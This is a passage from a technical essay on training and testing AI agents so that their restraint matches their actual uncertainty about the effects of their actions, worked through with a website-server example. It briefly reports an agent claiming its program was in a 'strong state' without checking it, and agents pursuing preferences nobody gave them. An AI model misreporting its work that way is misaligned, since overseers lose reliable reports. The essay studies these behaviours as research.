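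They measured changes in standard deviations to combine eight different tasks. In the table, R² is the share of variation that predictions and results have in common. The fourth column is R² divided by the third column.

| Model | R² | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
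| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

An agent choosing an action has only its prediction, so it needs to know what change to expect given that prediction. The fourth column shows this, and by this measure the models overestimate. For every unit of change that Opus 5.5 predicted, the actual change averaged 0.8. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the third column that every model underestimates large changes, which is true if we select the changes that turned out to be large and look back at the predictions. Both can be true because a forecaster that knows only part of what determines a result will fail to foresee the extreme ones.

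An agent that overestimates a multiplier can look cautious. Suppose the website agent believes each server takes off 2.5 points when the true figure is 2. If it ignores its uncertainty, then to remove 10 points it divides 10 by 2.5 and adds 4 servers, the same number as an agent that attenuates correctly.

The errors around these averages were large. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, with a spread of roughly 0.7 (assuming its errors were about the same size for all predictions). The ratio of the two, t, is about 1.1, so the attenuation formula would keep only a little over half of the certainty-equivalent action. Many changes to a program can't be made larger or smaller, but the figure shows how much uncertainty remains about a change's effect even when a leading model can read the change line by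 line.

Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for a program that detects toxic comments and 0.39 for one that identifies dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. An agent that scaled down its actions by the same proportion on every task would therefore be too cautious on some and too bold on others.

The models' predictions showed no sign of bias towards their own ideas. On average, they were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic than other models' predictions for the same ideas, a difference well within the noise. More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models, and Bansal and colleagues cite concurrent work showing that records of past experiments also improve predictions.

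Models can also predict the size of effects outside computing. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked them to forecast the results of economic studies from plans researchers had registered in advance. The forecasts were much better than predicting no effect or the average effect in other papers. However, the interventions were other people's, so the models weren't judging their own actions.

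Agents often express optimism about their own changes without giving a number. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research agents, one agent wrote that its program was in a "strong state" without first running a basic check. The program's average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the program the agent was trying to improve.

Asking an agent to imagine the result before acting may not help much. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found that much of the benefit of doing so comes from restating what the agent already knows. An agent that doesn't know whether adding a server takes off 1 point or 3 needs a measurement, because it can't find out by imagining the result.

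### Putting a range around the estimate

There is less evidence about the spread, partly because many tests don't require models to estimate it. For example, in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models give only the median of the expected gain. According to *QuantSightBench* (2026), most research on uncertainty in language models concerns questions with a fixed set of answers, and its methods don't extend to continuous quantities.

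In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent built on GLM-4.7 wrote programs to find patterns in DNA and, before each test, gave a range for the score it expected. Across five versions of the experiment, the score fell inside the range between 32% and 61% of the time. Smith gives no confidence level for the ranges, so these percentages alone don't prove that the ranges were too narrow. But in four of the five versions, most of the scores outside the range were below it, so the agent was too optimistic about its own code.

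The ranges never improved during a run, even though the agent could see its earlier predictions and results. Leaving out the prediction step didn't lower the scores. This suggests that giving an agent a record of its mistakes and asking it to improve isn't enough, at least for this model. An agent that can run code might do better by calculating the standard error from its records instead of guessing it.

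In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave models Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates of quantities, and asked for ranges with a stated confidence level. The models' 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 2.75 times what the ranges imply. The researchers could correct this from outside the models by widening the ranges until they covered 99% of answers. An operator could do the same for an agent, given enough past predictions of a similar kind.

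It may also be possible to estimate the spread from a model's internal activity. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained a small program to predict from this activity how much the model's numerical answers would vary if it were asked repeatedly. The resulting 90% ranges contained almost exactly 90% of the model's answers. The ranges measure how consistent a model is, not how accurate. A model that always answered 2 would have no spread, even if the true multiplier were 3.

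### What a wrong spread costs

Suppose the website agent knows that its multiplier averages 2 but is wrong about the standard deviation. It uses its estimate to decide how many servers to add, but the expected loss depends on the true value.

| Believed standard deviation | True standard deviation | Servers added | Expected loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
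| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 31.25 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 68 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 50 | 50 |

Overestimating the uncertainty costs 11.25 here, and underestimating it costs 18. Both errors change the action by 1.5 servers, but a server too many or too few matters more when the multiplier varies more. (As a proportion of the lowest possible loss, the overestimate is worse, at 56% compared with 36%.)

As the errors grow, underestimating uncertainty becomes increasingly worse than overestimating it. An agent that greatly overestimates its uncertainty does almost nothing, so its expected loss can't exceed 100, but the loss from underestimating has no limit. With 4 servers, the expected loss is 4 + 16*s*², which passes 100 once the true standard deviation exceeds about 2.45. If the agent were as overconfident as the models that Epstein and colleagues tested, the true standard deviation would be 2.75 when it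 believed the figure was 1. Its expected loss would then be 125, worse than doing nothing. The best action would be 1.7 servers, with an expected loss of about 65.

An agent may also know that it is unsure of the spread. If it thinks spreads of 1 and 2 are equally likely, it should average the two variances, 1 and 4, and use 2.5 in the formula. It then adds 3.1 servers, for an expected loss of 38.5, compared with 44 for adding 4 servers and 40.6 for adding 2.5. The best action under this doubt is closer to 2.5 servers, the more cautious choice, than to 4.

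These figures also assume that the mean is unbiased, since the formula can't correct for bias.

### Confidence in success

Most work on uncertainty in agents estimates how likely the agent is to succeed, which depends partly on how large a miss the operator accepts. Suppose the website agent adds 4 servers, and the load is equally likely to end up 6 points too high or 2 points too low. The spread of the multiplier is the same regardless of the operator's limit, but the agent's chance of success is 100% if the operator accepts misses of up to 7 points, 50% if the limit is 5 points, and zero if it is 1 point.

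Agents also often overestimate their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted success for 77% of their tasks but succeeded at 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates. Agents also tended to distinguish likely successes from likely failures better before starting than when reviewing the finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant.

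Other measures of uncertainty use the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. Oh and colleagues tested such measures, along with the confidence the agent stated in words, on customer-service tasks. They scored each measure by how often a failed run looked more uncertain than a successful one. The scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5, so several measures were little better than guessing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training can turn a weak agent's confidence at each step into a reliable early sign of whether it will succeed.

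Even a good warning of failure doesn't show what to do about it. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) went back to each step of 1,864 completed runs and tried four ways of correcting the agent, such as sending it feedback or letting a stronger model choose the next action. They let the agent continue after each correction, which gave about 82,000 alternative endings.

On tasks of controlling simulated apps, a combination of 14 uncertainty measures detected failing runs with a score of up to 0.73, but no single measure reliably identified the step where a correction would help. For one type of correction, the best measure's ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking by actual benefit. When an agent was going to succeed anyway, a correction at a random step lowered its average score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other,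 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured results of these corrections and limited how often it could interrupt successful runs. The monitor improved performance by 7.8 percentage points on average and, in 11 of 12 comparisons, beat the best of five earlier methods that used uncertainty as a trigger. It worked better because it learned how much a correction would help, whereas high uncertainty shows only that something may be wrong.

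This monitor still decides whether and when to intervene, not how large an action should be. The same is true of the agent methods in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems use uncertainty. These agents use uncertainty mainly to decide whether to abstain, ask a question or call a tool, often when it crosses a threshold. A website agent built this way might add all 5 servers when its uncertainty was below the threshold and ask the operator when it was above, but it would never add only 4 to allow for its uncertainty.

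## Training an agent to show calibrated restraint

Agents that use uncertainty mainly to decide whether to stop or ask still have to learn how much to do. The aim is *calibrated restraint*, which rises and falls with the agent's actual uncertainty about the effects of its actions. In principle, an agent can learn this without being taught Brainard's formula by practising on systems with different multipliers, as long as its score falls with the square of how far it misses the target.

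### Practice on many systems

Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of simulated websites, each with a gap of 10 points. Each added server reduces the load by 1 point on half of the websites (the weak ones) and by 3 points on the other half (the strong ones), and the agent can't tell which kind of website it has. After each attempt, the training algorithm shifts the agent towards actions that would have given a lower loss. If the agent adds 5 servers, it falls 5 points short on the weak websites and overshoots by 5 points on the strong ones. Because each server has three times the effect on the strong websites, training on them lowers the number of servers three times as strongly as training on the weak ones raises it. The two effects balance at 4 servers.

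For any mix of websites, let b be the multiplier of a single website and E[ ] the average over all of them. The average loss is g² − 2gaE[b] + a²E[b²], which is lowest at

a = g × E[b] / E[b²]

The average of b² equals the square of the average plus the variance, here 4 + 1, so this is Brainard's formula.

Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, proved a more general result for systems whose multipliers take new values at every step. They showed that policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a controller in the direction that improves its performance, reach the best controller. This holds with high probability even if the algorithm has only the results of trial runs, provided there are enough of them. Noisier multipliers slow training because the algorithm must take smaller steps and run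 more and longer trials.

In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) studied the case where each system keeps its own multiplier and a single controller without memory must control them all. Their training method lowers the average cost at every round, and under further conditions it reaches the best controller. It needs at least one controller that keeps every training system stable. On the simulated websites, if a gap lasts until the agent closes it, the best fixed response is 4.4 servers for every 10 points of gap. Above 6⅔ servers for every 10 points, the swings on the strong websites would grow at every step. If adding servers increased the load on some of the websites, no fixed response would be stable on all of them.

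A language-model agent can do better than this because it sees the results of its earlier actions, so training could also teach it to correct its first step once the load has changed.

### Cues about the spread

An agent that can't tell apart the systems it acts on can learn only one level of restraint for all of them. Suppose a developer trains an agent on three equally common kinds of website. The multiplier averages 2 on each kind, but its standard deviation is 0, 1 or 2. If the agent can identify the kind from a cue, such as whether the servers come from a familiar supplier, the best policy is to apply the formula separately to each kind. The table compares this policy with the best single action for all three kinds and with a fixed penalty on the size of the action.

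| Standard deviation | Servers with a cue | Loss | Servers without a cue | Loss | Servers with a fixed penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 3.5 | 21.1 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 50 | 3.5 | 58.5 | 4 | 68 |
| Average | | 23.3 | | 29.4 | | 30.7 |

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models' confidence in their answers. A model can be calibrated on average by giving its overall success rate on a problem, regardless of how much evidence it has. The paper therefore also requires that when the evidence changes, confidence changes by as much as the chance of success. The agent that always adds 3.5 servers has the right restraint on average but fails the equivalent requirement.

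A cue can also be a measurement. Suppose the training multipliers follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the agent tests one server before acting, with a measurement error of 1 point. The measured drop is only 0.1 points. The cautious rule adds 1 server, because it uses no prior information about the multiplier. An agent that has learned the distribution of multipliers should add 6.6, since the true multiplier averages about 1 among websites with that reading. Its expected loss is 31, compared with 81 for adding 1 server. But how well the agent's restraint works depends on how closely the systems it meets later match those it trained on. On a new kind of website where each server adds a point to the load, the same reading would lead the agent to a loss of 274, compared with 121 for the cautious rule.

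### Why a fixed penalty is a poor substitute

A developer could instead subtract a penalty of ρa² from the agent's score, where ρ is a number chosen in advance. If the agent treats its multiplier as exactly b, its best action is

a = bg / (b² + ρ)

This is the attenuation formula with ρ in place of the variance, so the two formulas agree only when ρ equals the variance. The table uses ρ = 1, which makes the agent act too little when the multiplier is certain and too much when its standard deviation is 2.

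Combining the penalty with varied training makes the agent too cautious even at a standard deviation of 1. The formula that Gravell and colleagues derive for the best controller adds the penalty to the variance term. For the website, this gives 20/(4 + 1 + 1), or 3⅓ servers, and the expected loss rises from 20 to 22.2.

The penalty's effect also depends on how the developer scales the rest of the score. If the developer doubles the weight on the squared gap, Brainard's answer is still 4 servers, but an agent with a known multiplier and a penalty of 1 would now add 4.4. A penalty on action size makes sense when the action has a real cost, such as rent, and the size of the penalty should then be based on that cost.

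### How wide the training range should be

Robotics engineers have the most experience with this kind of training, which they call *domain randomization*. They train a robot's controller in simulations where quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength vary from run to run, so that the controller works on a real robot that matches none of the simulations exactly.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, asked how wide the variation should be. They recommend sampling evenly from the systems that remain plausible given the data, so the range shrinks as the designer learns more. They proved that, with plenty of data, this method improves as fast as any method can, matching a controller that treats its estimates as exact. In simulations with little data, the method needed fewer experiments than that controller to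 keep the system stable, though they could not prove this advantage. Designing for the worst case also worked well with little data but improved more slowly as data increased.

Varying the training conditions doesn't always teach restraint. In one example, a gap grows by 5% at each step, but the controller's estimate of that growth is 1%. If it trusts the estimate, it removes 4.2% of the gap per step, which isn't enough to stop the gap growing. Training on a range of growth rates that included 5% would force the controller to act more strongly. This is again the effect of uncertain persistence, so a developer has to vary both the multiplier and the persistence if agents will be unsure of both.

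A range that is too wide makes a controller too cautious. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that the controller may behave conservatively even on the robot it was designed for. *Physical AI* (2026) says the extra caution may not fix the failures that occur in practice. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with a middle range, 0.27 with a wide one and 0.35 with a narrow one.

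Even modest variation during training can help. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two controllers to balance a pendulum on a simulated drone, one with the drone's mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10% and one with them fixed. The controller trained with variation had a slightly lower average score during training (398 compared with 428), but scored higher on 1,000 test runs with varied drones (643 compared with 440). These scores don't show that it took smaller actions, because it may have learned a different way to balance.

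*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) concludes that conservatism helps when the real system is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and otherwise reduces performance. An agent that sees a cue about its uncertainty could avoid much of this loss by reserving its caution for unfamiliar systems.

### What pass/fail rewards do to the result

Most training for language-model agents doesn't use quadratic loss. Oh and colleagues note that the reward for an agent's run is usually a simple check of whether it succeeded.

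Suppose the website agent scores 1 if the load ends within 1 point of the target and 0 otherwise. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 1 or 3, adding 4 servers never succeeds. Adding 3⅓ succeeds whenever the multiplier is 3, and adding 10 succeeds whenever it is 1, so both actions score one-half on average, even though their expected quadratic losses are 22 and 200. Widening the tolerance to 7 points also hides differences, because every action from 3 to 5⅔ servers then gets a perfect score.

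With a smoother distribution, a pass/fail reward does produce attenuation, but a different amount. For a narrow tolerance and a normally distributed multiplier with mean b and standard deviation s, the best action is

a = 2g / (b + √(b² + 4s²))

Choosing five servers succeeds if the multiplier is close to 2, its most likely value. Choosing fewer requires a higher, less likely multiplier, but an error in the multiplier then changes the load less, so a wider range of multipliers leads to success. The table compares this with quadratic loss.

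| t | Best action, quadratic loss | Best action, pass/fail | Quadratic loss from the pass/fail action | Lowest possible quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.14 | 20.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.09 | 52.8 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.95 | 98.1 | 80 |

The difference is trivial at t = 2. At t = 0.5, the agent trained on pass/fail rewards does almost twice as much as it should and performs barely better than one that does nothing. A pass/fail reward scores every failure the same, so it doesn't discourage the very large misses that make strong action so harmful when uncertainty is high.

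Pass/fail rewards also give the training algorithm less to learn from. With t = 2 and a tolerance of 1 point, choosing 5 servers succeeds 15.9% of the time and choosing 4.14 succeeds 17.5%. The algorithm would need nearly 4,000 attempts at each action to distinguish these rates at two standard errors. With quadratic loss, about 320 attempts at each would distinguish 5 servers from 4.

Similarly, Li and colleagues' monitor worked better when they trained it on the size of each correction's effect rather than on yes-or-no labels.

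### A language model in six simulated economies

*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, October 2026) describes a training setup much closer to Brainard's original problem. The setup connects a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to six simulated economies built on standard macroeconomic models. At each of four turns, the language model receives the state of the economy and a summary of how economic news has changed. It then chooses a policy instrument and how far to move it, and the simulator computes what happens next.

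The loss is a weighted sum of squared misses on targets such as inflation and output. The reward is

c × tanh(Δ) − ρu²

minus penalties for invalid commands and, optionally, for very volatile news. Here Δ is the improvement in the loss since the last turn, as a share of the initial loss, u is the size of the action, and c and ρ are constants. The tanh function flattens out at both ends, so the first term always lies between −c and c. If the loss starts at 100, a turn that raises it to 400 scores almost as well as one that raises it to 10,000. This reward would therefore do little to discourage the rare disasters that make the plug-in rule so costly. The second term is a fixed penalty, which is the same for an instrument with a well-known effect as for an unfamiliar one.

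Dubey and colleagues are concerned that this reward may lead to too little action. The model receives the penalty at once, but a policy may take several quarters to work. Early in training, before the model has found a policy that works, doing little can look safest. They call this an "inaction ravine". If the website's servers took a day to start working and the agent's score covered only the first hour, a penalty of a² would take 16 points off the score for adding 4 servers and nothing off for adding none. The agent would learn to add none, no matter how accurate its estimate of the multiplier was.

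Whether a model gets out of the ravine may depend on the training algorithm. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the reward still to come at each point in a run, so it can credit an early action whose benefit comes later. GRPO has no critic. It starts several runs from the same state, four in this setup, and compares their total rewards. Every action in a run gets the same credit, even if the first was good and the second was bad. If all four runs get the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from them, so it would not change a model that does nothing in every run.

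Dubey and colleagues expect PPO to outperform GRPO, and by more as delays grow. They cite Wang and Ammanabrolu's study of text-based games, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded at a hard task 59% of the time with PPO and 2% with GRPO. With a larger model, the gap narrowed to 72% versus 36%. That evidence comes from games, and Dubey and colleagues had not yet reported results from their own comparison or for two other hypotheses: that starting from examples made by simple policy rules helps a model explore, and that training in several economies helps it in a new one.

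Besides checks that the simulators work, the reported results are the effects of five hand-chosen actions. In a recession, a small interest rate cut raised the short-term loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. A rate rise during a burst of rising costs raised the loss from 2,664 to 2,996. Only a small rate rise during stagflation (high inflation in a weak economy) helped, lowering the loss by 1.6 points. That case also gave more weight to inflation than the case with the larger rise, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size.

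These figures support Dubey and colleagues' worry about short horizons, because a policy that might help later can look harmful at first. A model trained on a short-horizon score could learn to act less, but its restraint would come from the timing of the score. The researchers plan to try longer forecasts and to compare each run with one that is identical except that the model does nothing.

To produce attenuation, the training would also have to vary how strongly each instrument works. Training across the six economies may do this to some extent, since the same interest rate change has different effects in each. But if the model can identify which economy it is in, it can learn a separate response for each and has no uncertainty about the instruments' strength to allow for.

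### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to train a model to report its uncertainty accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that pass/fail rewards encourage guessing, since a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. They had a model give its confidence q, from 0 to 1, with each answer, and changed the reward to

correct − (q − correct)²

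where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasts. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model earns most by reporting q = p, and its expected reward is then p². It therefore still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest reports of confidence, but it can lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose. A model with a 50% chance of being right would expect to score −0.19 if it reported that confidence honestly. It could score zero by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting no confidence in it. Damani and colleagues show that this can't happen with the Brier score, because its penalty is bounded.

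A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 20,000 questions, some with key evidence missing. The average difference between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the pass/fail reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy barely differed (63.0% and 62.1%). The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the difference was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after pass/fail training and 0.21 after training with the new reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

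The same idea could help with multipliers, where models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The agent would state a mean and a standard deviation for the multiplier before adding servers, and the developer would score both against the actual change in load. The developer could then tell whether an agent holds back because it is unsure of the multiplier or because it overestimates it.

A model may report its uncertainty well and still not act on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was less likely to answer a question when its confidence was low, even without instructions about when to abstain. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models abstained less than their stated confidence justified. Their confidence stayed stable and was still higher for answers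 that were more likely to be correct, but they didn't use it properly when deciding whether to answer. A developer who wants calibrated restraint therefore needs to reward a model for acting on its uncertainty as well as for reporting it accurately.

### Whether trained restraint carries over to new tasks

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent on varied multipliers and then checked whether it attenuates on a new kind of task. The closest evidence comes from training for other kinds of robustness and caution.

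Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, applied domain randomization to a 3-billion-parameter model that calls software tools. They trained it on requests with typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions, then tested it on temporary errors, such as timeouts, that were absent from its training. These errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 percentage points for a model with ordinary training and by 23.1 points for the model trained with domain randomization.

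The new model did better mainly because it tried again more often. Among the failed runs, it gave up in about 240, down from 380, but made a wrong call in about 460, up from 428. The variation in training made the model act more, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded correct calls and didn't make strong actions riskier than weak ones. Varied training can teach restraint only if the systems differ in how strongly actions work and the score reflects the harm from overshooting.

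Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach agents a specific degree of caution about money and other resources. They reasoned that a misaligned AI might cooperate in return for a modest, certain payment if it disliked risk enough. They wanted the agent to value a coin flip for $100 at about $38, and so prefer a certain $40, but to take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5. They gave one copy of a model a set of written principles, including "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained another copy, which didn't see the principles, to respond in the same way.

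Four models were trained on open-ended situations and tested on numerical gambles, then on decisions in other forms. In some of these later tests the model had to act through a tool, and in others it had to divide a budget freely or interpret words like "likely". On these later tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with about half the time for models trained directly on the original gambles. For the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The Gemma models' caution carried over strongly to decisions about computing time but less to decisions about lives or a user's money.

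The right degree of caution was harder to transfer. The larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every test item where the two options were almost equally good. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which was unintended. In an agent that has to act now for a later benefit, this could lead to the same inaction that Dubey and colleagues fear.

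The description of a task can also change how cautious a model is. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested were risk-averse to some extent, and that Claude Opus 5 was considerably more so than other leading models. In nine of thirteen scenarios, Opus 5 was more cautious when the payoffs came with a story than when they were presented alone. An agent like this might add fewer servers for a hospital's website than for a shop's, even if it knew the multiplier equally well in both cases. A developer can make this less likely by varying the story and the spread of the multiplier independently in training, so that only the spread predicts how much restraint works best.

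## Testing whether restraint is calibrated

Suppose an agent adds 4 servers to close a gap of 10, when the multiplier's average value calls for 5. The agent may be allowing correctly for uncertainty about the multiplier, or it may cut every action by a fifth however uncertain the multiplier is. A tester can find out which by changing only the multiplier's spread and checking whether the action changes by the right amount.

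### The test and its controls

The load is again 10 points above target, and each added server lowers it by 2 points on average. The tester tells the agent that it can change the number of servers only once, and that its score falls with the square of the remaining gap. The agent can rent fractions of a server, since rounding would hide small differences. The agent should take 100% of the certainty-equivalent action when the multiplier's standard deviation is 0, 80% when it is 1 (t = 2) and 50% when it is 2 (t = 1).

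The simplest way to get a standard deviation of 2 is to make the multiplier either 0 or 4. But an agent could then reach the right answer, 2.5 servers, by dividing 10 by 4 and ignoring the case where servers do nothing. A multiplier that is 1 on 80% of websites and 6 on the other 20% has the same mean and standard deviation, and doesn't allow this shortcut.

Controls show whether the agent is responding to the right kind of uncertainty. In one, traffic may push the load 10 points up or down, which should not change the agent's action. Another uses the two-hour example, where servers are expensive in the first hour and the remaining overload may disappear or double. This should raise the first action from 2.5 servers to 3.33.

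In the last control, the load rises by a further 10 points when the servers are strong and falls by 10 when they are weak, so the best number of servers to add is 6. A 5-point shock would be a poor choice because the best number would then be 5, which an agent that ignored its uncertainty would also add.

The table compares the best action with what four simpler agents would do.

| Version of the task | Best action | Ignores uncertainty | Always cuts a fifth | Cuts a fifth if anything is uncertain | Knows only the attenuation formula |
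|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier exactly 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Multiplier 1 or 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Multiplier 1 or 6, mean 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Multiplier exactly 2, uncertain traffic | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Multiplier exactly 2, costly servers, uncertain persistence | 3.33 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Multiplier 1 or 3, matching shock | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that always cuts its action by a fifth is right only when the multiplier is 1 or 3. Applying only the formula gives an agent four right answers, but it fails where it should act more strongly because of uncertainty.

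Each version should start in a new conversation, because an agent that saw all six together could work out what the tester was varying. The tester also needs many runs of each version, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka similarly switched off every difficulty except one in their grid game, but they played only five games per setting. If an agent's answers had a standard deviation of one server, the difference between 5 and 4 servers would be only 1.6 standard errors with five runs of each version, compared with 3.2 with twenty.

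### Scoring the answers

The *slope* of the agent's actions against the best actions measures how well the agent responds to the spread. The tester should calculate it from the first three versions only. Across all six versions, the agent that always cuts a fifth would have a slope of 0.24, because expensive servers lower both its action and the best one.

*Excess expected loss* is the agent's expected loss minus the lowest possible loss, and shows how much the agent's errors matter. The table gives both measures for the first three versions, in which the best action averages 3.83 servers.

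| Agent | Slope | Average action | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1 | 3.83 | 0 |
| Reduces its action by half the right amount | 0.5 | 4.42 | 4.6 |
| Always adds one server too few | 1 | 2.83 | 5.7 |
| Always cuts a fifth | 0 | 4 | 7.3 |
| Ignores uncertainty | 0 | 5 | 18.3 |

Neither measure is enough alone, because an agent can do well on one without responding to the spread at all. The agent that always adds one server too few has a perfect slope, and the agent that always cuts a fifth has less than half the excess loss of the one that ignores uncertainty.

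In these simple tasks, the tester can calculate the expected loss directly from the action. In a realistic simulation, they would have to estimate it by running each action from identical starting states with identical shocks, as Dubey and colleagues plan to do for their simulated economies. They will also report the economic loss separately from the training reward. This matters here because a reward that penalizes action size would make an agent that acts too little look better than it is.

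### What an action reveals about beliefs

The tester can also work backwards from an action to the variance that would justify it. Rearranging the attenuation formula gives

s² = bg/a − b²

For the website, the implied variance is 20/a − 4, where a is the number of servers added. Adding 4 servers implies a variance of 1, and adding 2.5 implies a variance of 4. Adding more than 5 implies a negative variance, which is impossible, so no belief about the spread alone could justify it.

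Before the agent acts, the tester can ask it to estimate the mean and standard deviation. If it reports a standard deviation of 2 but adds 4 servers, its action implies a standard deviation of only 1. People show similar mismatches in experiments, and Wolff and Bauer (2018) suggest this happens because people are unsure of their own beliefs. In their model, a person has a range of possible beliefs and draws one each time they need it, so the belief they report may differ from the one they act on.

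If an agent behaves like this, the mismatches should average out over many runs, provided the tester calculates the implied variance for each run before averaging. Averaging the server counts first gives the wrong variance. Suppose the agent draws a standard deviation of 0 half the time and 2 the other half. It adds 5 or 2.5 servers, for an average of 3.75, which implies a variance of 1.33. But the variances it acts on are 0 and 4, which average 2. A difference that remains after many runs suggests that the agent isn't using the beliefs it reports, or that it is minimizing a different loss.

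A single action can't show which belief or preference made an agent hold back. Suppose the tester says the multiplier is exactly 2, and the agent adds 4 servers instead of 5. It may think the multiplier is really 2.5, it may think the variance is 1 higher than the tester said, or it may believe the tester but dislike large actions, which is equivalent to adding a penalty of a². The table shows what each agent would do in other versions of the test.

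| Version of the task | Thinks the mean is 2.5 | Adds 1 to the variance | Has a penalty of a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier exactly 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Multiplier 1 or 3 | 3.45 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Multiplier 1 or 6, mean 2 | 2.44 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Multiplier exactly 2, squared gap counts double | 4 | 4 | 4.44 |

Varying the spread separates the agent that misjudges the mean from the other two, though the differences are small. But an agent with needless extra variance and an agent with a penalty would give identical answers for any gap, mean or spread. The tester can separate them by doubling the weight on the squared gap, which makes the penalty matter less but doesn't change beliefs about the multiplier. Asking the agent for its estimate of the multiplier's standard deviation would also help, if its answer is reliable.

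Agents may well have preferences that nobody gave them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka never told their agents to save steps or raise their score, but several seemed to do so at the expense of finishing the game. GPT-5 mini used the fewest steps on every grid size but did not have the highest success rate on any.

An agent's loss may also grow faster or slower than the square of the miss. Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, found that the penalty people place on errors in pointing and tracking tasks grows as the error raised to a power of about 1.69, so a miss twice as large is about 3.2 times as bad, rather than four times. With that loss and a multiplier of 1 or 3, the best number of servers is 3.76. A tester who assumed quadratic loss would conclude that the agent believed the multiplier's standard deviation was 1.15,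 when the agent had correctly believed it was 1.

Researchers who study human movement face the same problem, and some try to estimate a person's loss from their behaviour instead of assuming it. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted To The Noise Characteristics Of The Human Sensorimotor* (2021) does this for movements in which stronger commands to the muscles produce more random error. It separates the person's inferences about the world from the experimenter's inferences about the person. A tester has to separate the agent's inferences from their own in the same way, because an agent may act well on evidence that the tester has misread.

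### How people behave in similar experiments

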